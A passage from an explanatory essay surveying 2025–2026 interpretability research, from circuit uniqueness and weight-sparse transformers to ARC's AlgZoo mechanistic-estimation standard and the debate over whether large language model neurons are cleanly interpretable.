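Some of this variety may be less serious than the totals suggest. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one redundant neuron, and many would presumably fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The networks were also trained to do very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained them on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model does far more than four tasks, so it may allow fewer explanations. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away, and according to *The Dead Salmons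 of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and minimality.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists already accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They use whichever is more convenient.

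This is a good reply wherever the rival circuits agree. If all 85 imply that changing a certain neuron will change the answer, we can rely on that without knowing which circuit is right. But unlike the two versions of mechanics, circuits that agree on every input tested so far may disagree about a new one. Researchers can then choose an experiment for which the circuits predict different results. If no experiment separates the circuits, researchers can report them all, as *The Dead Salmons* recommends. Ablation alone often can't separate them when a network has backup pathways, so researchers need more targeted interventions.

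### Making circuits simpler

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one concept across many neurons.

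They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well, with everything else fixed at its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model.

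Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model should wrongly close only one list when a nested list is long, because the extra tokens lower the average. To use invented numbers, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that a circuit has explained a behaviour, because the explanation predicted a surprising failure and the reason for it.

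Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making them harder to interpret. They worked through three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. They accept that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In a post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they say they are unlikely ever to train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

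*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers make sense individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

Ordinary models may have simpler circuits than researchers thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using its neurons directly, without an SAE or transcoder. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the combined output that a layer's neurons write to the residual stream. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's influence made them as small as circuits of SAE features.

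The main test was whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". Faithfulness and completeness were both measured on a scale where 1 is the full model's score and 0 is the score with every candidate part ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 by itself (faithfulness), and the model without it scores 0 (completeness). This is an easier standard than checking every subset. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, came close to perfect on both measures. A circuit that also specified the connections needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

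Arora and colleagues also repeated a study of how models name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, and swapping in features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. The 23 fell into the same six groups as Claude's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as their roles suggested.

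The labels came from Transluce's catalogue of Llama neurons, which helped the researchers find a mechanism because they already knew which 257 neurons to look up. They still consider such circuits too large for people to interpret easily. Of the 257 neurons, 23 have clear labels and the other 234 remain to be explained.

### What one more circuit adds

A tested circuit adds more to our understanding than a tested label, because it can explain why the model behaves differently on two inputs. The list-closing circuit, for example, explains why the model treats short and long lists differently. But an untested attribution graph adds only a hypothesis, and such graphs are now easy to make. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone generate them for popular open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers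 at five organisations. Someone could produce thousands of these graphs without testing any of them.

Circuits are also hard to count, because nobody knows where one behaviour ends and the next begins. We could make 10,000 graphs for the 10,000 sums, or one diagram of the features they share. The single diagram would be a better explanation because it would also show what the sums have in common, and this kind of progress makes a catalogue of circuits shorter.

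A new circuit is most valuable when it connects to circuits that researchers already understand. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit contained induction heads, which were known from earlier work. In this circuit, the heads passed on a name's position instead of predicting the next word, so the finding also improved the earlier, incomplete description of induction heads. By contrast, a circuit for one more kind of sentence, made of parts that appear in no other circuit, would explain little beyond that kind of sentence.

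## What complete understanding of a small network requires

A circuit can pass every test its discoverers think of while most of the rest of the network remains unexplained. Researchers need a standard that applies to the whole network to know when they have finished explaining it. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) proposes one and tries it on networks small enough to study weight by weight.

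The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or weights, that learned simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. The next largest network they have studied in depth has 432, and they have not managed to explain it.

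### An explanation as an estimate

Training selects a network for its performance, so ARC tries to explain that performance. An explanation is then a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights and structure. The usual way to measure accuracy is to run the network on random inputs and count the correct answers. This assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones, and it doesn't show why the network is as accurate as it is.

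The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference. Suppose a network's structure gives a rough reason to expect an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest, so with a million possible inputs it would estimate the average as 0.0001. It could give an estimate of 1 only if the network's structure provided a reason to expect 1 on every input.

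The same rule applies inside the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) adds that researchers may not assume two neurons are correlated just because their activations were correlated on 100 samples. Feature labels, detection scores and the average effects of ablations all come from samples, so by this standard they can help researchers find an explanation but can't be part of it.

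A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. If a network chooses among ten positions, we could estimate its accuracy at 10 percent without looking at any of its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p and someone runs it on N random inputs, the typical error is:

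√(p(1 − p) / N)

The 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Estimating that accuracy from 100 runs gives a typical error of 2.1 percentage points, and using 10,000 runs reduces the error to 0.2. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A mechanistic estimate has to achieve an error as small with no more multiplications.

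ARC conjectures that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation about as long as the network's list of weights or shorter. It calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. An explanation containing only the accuracy would pass too easily, so the full version requires the method to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network. Because an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC also adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered copies.

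The other way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting. A result that had a 50 percent chance carries one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row carry ten bits. A network with random weights would almost never find the second-largest number reliably, so high accuracy is very surprising until someone explains it. But the explanation may itself rely on unlikely facts about the weights, and these count too:

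total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have it

ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied. If only one random network in 2⁴⁰ would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits of selection. ARC calls an understanding full if its total surprise is no higher than that. A higher total means the explanation treats facts with a common cause as separate coincidences. For example, a list of a million inputs that the network gets right would account for its accuracy on them, but the list would contain a huge number of coincidences.

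### Ten weights and 40 bits

The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁. Its task is to pick the position of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two. At each step, each neuron multiplies the new number and both neurons' previous activations by weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU. The network then scores each position and picks the one with the higher score.

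ARC's researchers built a version by hand that always gives the right answer, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Its first neuron ends at x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and at 0 otherwise, and its second does the same for x₀ − x₁. With inputs 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, so the first position scores −2 and the second scores 2. The network therefore picks the second position, where the 1 is.

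The trained network has less tidy weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000. The researchers proved that the second position's score minus the first's always has the form:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both coefficients are positive, but their values depend on which neurons are active, which divides the possible input pairs into six regions. In four of them, the network is always right if a particular coefficient is the larger of the two. For instance, if both inputs are positive and x₁ is well above x₀, Δ must be negative when a₀ is smaller than a₁, and the network correctly picks the first position. In the other two regions, x₀ and x₁ are close, so the coefficients need to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048.

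The error rate follows from that last figure. On a plot of x₀ against x₁, the network's boundary between its two answers is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct boundary, x₀ = x₁. The network is wrong in the two wedges between these lines, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs are normally distributed, so every direction on the plot is equally likely. Since a full circle is 2π radians, the network should err about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 pairs, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

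ARC's accounting of the surprise in this explanation counts every fact that the researchers had to check:

| What they checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Whether the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
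| Total | 40 |

The rest of the argument would hold for any network that passed these checks, so it adds no surprise. Almost no surprise remains after the argument either, because its estimate is nearly exact. The researchers think training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This judgement is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because nobody measured how much selection training applied, and a weight's sign counts as one bit only if we thought beforehand that positive and negative were equally likely.

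The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Even for a network this small, checking each region separately would be a poor explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For a long enough sequence, the checks would contain more bits than the weights, which limit how much selection training can have supplied. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They also used what they learned to build a network by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time, but they are less sure that their understanding is complete.

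### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input. It has far too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for features in its neurons, as other interpretability researchers would, and used the weights to derive approximate formulas for five of them.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. At the next step, neuron 2 adds neuron 4's value to its own to get the new maximum, which three other neurons use. The last column of the table shows what the formulas give when the first five numbers are 2, 5, 9, 4 and 7.

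| Neuron | What it approximately holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest | 9 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that record | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the number one step before the latest | 2 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the number two steps before the latest | 0 |

Neuron 1 is at 0 because it leaves out the 9. The largest remaining number is 7, the second-largest in the sequence. Leaving out any other number would have kept the maximum at 9. A network that did this for every position would therefore have the information to locate the largest number and find the size of the second-largest. The researchers built such a network by hand with 22 neurons, and it is right 99 percent of the time.

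These formulas are far more informative than labels because they come from the weights, give a value for every input, and show how the neurons work together. But nobody can use them to work out why the trained network is right 95.3 percent of the time rather than 80 or 99. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections and no formula. The researchers also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. The trained network makes almost five times as many mistakes as the handmade one, so an explanation has to account for those mistakes as well as the method.

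Approximate formulas cause a further difficulty. If the network scores the right position 0.1 above the next-highest one on some input, and errors in our formulas could change that difference by 0.2, we can't tell which position the network will choose. To estimate its accuracy, we need to know how often such close calls occur and how the errors change the scores, and both depend on all 16 neurons together. Correct formulas for only five neurons therefore don't give us a proportional part of the estimate, and approximate formulas for all 16 might still be too inaccurate to produce one.

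ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network. Some readers soon described more of its neurons. One found that the activations of four neurons closely followed a formula based on the largest number, the second-largest and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that ablating almost any neuron badly reduced the accuracy, so the network needs the unexplained neurons too. Setting every number except the largest two to zero raised the accuracy to 100 percent, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause the mistakes by interfering. But these readers made their observations by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would require deriving the same patterns from the weights.

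### Progress since the challenge

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which introduced a separate contest, said that good estimation methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". The most recent advances concern networks with random weights.

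Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the average output of such a network without running it. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and work out the distribution of the activations one layer at a time. For example, if a neuron's total before the ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation is about 0.40. Wu and colleagues also track how neurons vary together in pairs and larger groups, and how far their activations depart from a normal distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. In theory its advantage grows with the width of the layers, but it breaks down as networks get deeper.

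*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this result to the starting case of a proof by induction. The remaining step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder. A random network has learned nothing, so an accurate estimate of its output doesn't explain any learned mechanism. By late 2025, ARC's furthest progress on trained networks was substantial but incomplete. It was on a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changed only the weights after that layer.

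The contest, which ARC runs with the competition host AIcrowd, also uses random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used networks with layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October 2026. A winning entry would improve the starting case but would not explain the 432-parameter network.

ARC's wider plan, which Winer described in June 2026, is to monitor a model's training, detect each piece of structure as it forms in the weights, and pass it to an estimator as advice. Developers could then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic and train it to lower that estimate. The plan still needs a way to describe real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which no simple formula generates.

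Winer also explains that nobody could check a model for deception one neuron at a time, because deception would come from interactions among many neurons. An analysis therefore has to divide the model into pieces that are simple and that can't combine in ways the analysis ignores. The five formulas for the 432-parameter network meet only the first condition.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and an attempt to do without one has largely failed. ARC's researchers had conjectured that a mechanistic method can always do slightly better than sampling. If so, they could have looked for mechanistic methods without defining the term, by searching for methods that beat sampling by that margin, which AI systems can do well. But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had found a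 counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method do as well as sampling, but it means people still have to judge whether an estimate is mechanistic.

### Rival explanations of small networks

Before AlgZoo, researchers had studied small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed how a small transformer did this with 113 numbers instead of 12. It arranged the numbers around circles and added their angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2.

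Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks used a different method, which they called the Pizza, naming the original the Clock. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle but takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, on a line through the centre that also passes through 30 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, so the network can read the answer from the line. The method fails for 10 and 4, which are on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on the line for every answer. Pizza networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

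Both kinds of network represent numbers on circles, so someone who looked only at those representations might conclude that the networks work the same way. But the two explanations make different predictions, since only a Pizza network should become less confident when the numbers are nearly opposite on one of its circles. The research institute IAIFI concludes that researchers can't assume a network will learn an algorithm they already know, and will need to map the range of algorithms that networks can learn.

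Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that learned group operations. A group is a set of things that combine according to certain rules, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where doing one shuffle after another gives a third. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied similar networks and concluded that they sort shuffles into sets, such as all those that move the first card to third place. Each team had experimental evidence for its account. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), Kvinge and colleagues recovered some abstract structure from small networks trained on group operations, but not the concept of an identity element, which in the card example is the shuffle that leaves every card where it is.

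### Proofs as a test of understanding

A numerical test can help settle such disagreements. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by whether it leads to a short proof that a network is accurate. They studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a sequence. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes a lot of computation and doesn't explain how the network works. A proof that uses the network's structure can cover many sequences at once. It might show that the network always attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Such a proof usually guarantees only a minimum accuracy, which is lower than the true accuracy.

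The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing these proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding led to guarantees closer to the true accuracy.

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the test to the group networks later in 2024. Both earlier explanations had identified real structure, but they left out too much for the researchers to derive a useful guarantee from either. Using a fuller account that drew on both, they proved that 45 percent of the networks they trained on shuffles of five cards were at least 95 percent accurate. Checking the proof took about a third as long as trying every input.

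The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes its own aim as a similar combination of interpretability and formal verification. The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat small errors. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 minor details, each of which could change a score by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all change the score in the same direction, for a total of 1. If the details are unrelated, their effects will mostly cancel and change the score by about 0.1. A mechanistic estimate may assume that the details are unrelated unless something in the network suggests otherwise, so it can be much closer to the truth, but it can't guarantee anything.

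### Whether the standard asks for too much

A good estimate might not help a person understand the network. Wu and colleagues' method can involve tracking how every group of three neurons in a layer varies together, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million such groups. ARC accepts this and expects that a full explanation could be as long as the network, just as incomprehensible, and used only by an algorithm. It suggests that "interpretability" may not be the right word for the work.

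Meeting ARC's standard is therefore not enough for understanding in the ordinary sense, and it may not be necessary either. Mechanics understand car engines well enough to repair and improve them, but manufacturers find out how often an engine will break down by running engines and counting the failures, not by deducing it from the drawings. ARC's researchers likewise understood enough of the 432-parameter network to build a more accurate one by hand, though with more neurons. They seem to have explained something about the network, even though they couldn't calculate the last few percentage points of its accuracy.

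The standard is most useful for exposing gaps. Trying to calculate a number from a description of five neurons shows that the 11 missing neurons matter, even though the description may have seemed to explain the network. Labels and circuit diagrams are rarely tested this way, because nobody is required to state how much of the model's performance such descriptions account for.

People's goals for interpretability also affect how strict the standard should be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly. Someone who wants to catch one kind of misbehaviour may need to understand only a small part of the model.

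ARC is concerned instead with failures too rare to show up in tests. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by chance would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether people can read the explanation, but a mistake about how the parts interact would make the estimate badly wrong. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

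The failure to fully explain a 432-parameter network has less clear implications for language models with billions of parameters. ARC argues that language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully should first be able to explain these networks. That argument is persuasive for full understanding, but some individual behaviours of a large model could still be easier to explain than the whole of a tiny one. A network with only 16 neurons has to use nearly all of them for everything it does, whereas a larger one may have room to keep its mechanisms separate.

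## How much of a large language model has been understood

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of the neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. That month, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article, "We were looking at it wrong". These are percentages of different things, so both could be right.

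### What each percentage counts

A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. Most current language models use another kind of neuron, which computes two totals from the same inputs. It passes the first total through a function similar to a ReLU and multiplies the result by the second total, which may be negative. If that result is 3 and the second total is 2, the activation is 6, but if the second total is −2, the activation is −6. A positive activation adds the neuron's output direction to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calls each sign of a neuron's activation a pole. A neuron's two poles may respond to quite different texts.

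Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, for a total of about 3.3 million poles. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent, or about 65,000 to 130,000 poles. If a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole. Neither count covers the attention heads or how the neurons work together.

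Hilton's figure is a share of a model's "inner workings", which have no agreed unit. The phrase could refer to the model's parts, its behaviours or whatever produces its overall performance. Nobody has met ARC's own standard even for a network with 432 parameters, so by that standard the share for a top model would be close to zero. The figure makes most sense as a rough judgement of progress towards explaining the whole model.

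### The case for clean neurons

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He worked on InceptionV1, the image model with the well-known neuron for both cats and cars. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, the neuron actually detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and fireboat spray activate its positive pole, while balls, wheels and other round things activate its negative pole.

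Researchers had misread the neuron partly because they relied on feature visualisations. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the program that generated the visualisations tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team adjusted the program to stay closer to the way real images activate the network, and looked at both poles.

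The other classic example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in an unlikely combination of neurons for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including cars, and later layers send the signal to separate circuits for cars and dogs. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of the kind they thought they had found.

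Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then also detects related things, and then things related to those. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

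He also gave InceptionV1 a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. In another experiment, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. One neuron then covered curves and rings, which had previously taken ten separate curve detectors, whereas the superposition hypothesis suggests that so few neurons would have to combine unrelated features.

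These experiments are good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's messy neurons. But some networks do use superposition, since the tiny ones Elhage and colleagues trained stored more features than they had dimensions. Language models may also differ from image models, where neighbouring concepts often look alike.

Recursive generalization is harder to test than a claim about V shapes, because a long enough chain can connect almost any two concepts. 高 describes a neuron whose responses expand from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Researchers could check whether such chains mean anything by taking texts that activate two unrelated neurons, telling a judge that they all activate the same neuron, and asking the judge to connect them. If the judge finds convincing chains for these false pairs too, finding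 one for a real neuron is weak evidence. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better test, because its responses have to appear in the order the chain predicts. Cammarata says this has held up everywhere he has looked.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

OpenAI's 2023 project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

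The rise to 90 percent reflects several changes. Qwen3-32B is a newer and much larger model, and the researchers have better tools. They also changed the unit, from neurons to poles, and the test, from how well a label predicts activations to whether a pole has one main job. We can't tell from the two percentages how much each change contributed. Applying the 2026 method to GPT-2 XL could show how much of the difference comes from the model.

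The newer figure also depends on how many weak activations the researchers include. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the time. Cammarata's tool classified some of this neuron's activity as unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". In small samples of strong activations, he puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it.

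### Testing the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more precise measurements from a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first tested how much of this activity the model needs. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by only 2.9 percent. The model therefore relies mainly on a few neurons for each token, which would make it easier to study if researchers can explain those few. This doesn't mean that 92.2 percent of the neurons could be removed permanently, because a neuron that is weak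 on one token may be strong on the next.

They next traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the cases in which a neuron plays the same role into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The modes therefore reflect what a neuron does as well as when it is active.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge who read a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. As with SAE labels, using random text makes this an easy test, and a description that passes it can still cause many false alarms. In a harder test, the agents used the descriptions to write texts, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

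The descriptions could also partly replace the neurons. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a simulator had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of that, the simulation undoes about 0.0058, which is 73 percent of the repairable damage and 58 percent of the total.

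Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic and that their simulations cover only strong activations. They argue that strong activations matter most, because a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range. But the result concerns one neuron at a time. If a simulator replaced every neuron at once, small errors in early layers would change the inputs to later ones, and the total damage might be much greater than the sum of the individual errors.

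### Larger models need more neurons

The measurement of how much activity a model needs came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They kept the limit of a 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5 percent, or about 286,000. The larger model is cleaner when measured by share, but anyone who wants to explain what it does on a single token has to account for twenty times as many neurons.

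They also questioned how small the share is in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, but left untouched an additional expert that handles every token. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18 percent. If researchers instead rank all the active neurons together, they have to keep the strongest 12 percent for the same rise in loss. Twelve percent is still a small share, so the correction weakens the claim without overturning it.

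Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only medical texts, its neurons can respond only to medical texts, even if they would also respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. They haven't yet repeated this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They plan to test Cammarata's 90 percent figure next.

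### Different inputs with the same output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a different defense of neurons, based on what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have nothing obvious in common, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. The neuron's label in Transluce's catalogue, which describes when it is active, doesn't mention John.

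In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This result and the 90 percent figure support each other, but they measure different things. A neuron could contribute "John" on one input and "tennis" on another, but never both at once, and it would score well on the first measure even though it contributes two unrelated concepts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still make sense of them, but no single neuron explains how the model knows the fact.

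### Whether clean neurons solve the main problem

The essay caused great excitement. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Many other specialists were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

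Potts's first objection is somewhat weaker now that the companion paper has provided measurements, but his second remains strong. In 2024, an Anthropic update in the Transformer Circuits Thread already discussed obstacles other than superposition, including how to turn a very large number of understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model. Clean neurons would remove the obstacle of superposition, but not this one. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

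Interpretable neurons would still save a lot of work, because researchers could trace circuits through them directly, as Arora and colleagues did, without first training an SAE or transcoder that leaves part of the model's activity unexplained. Neurons also don't depend on the random seed used to train such a tool, so two laboratories studying the same model would at least be describing the same parts.

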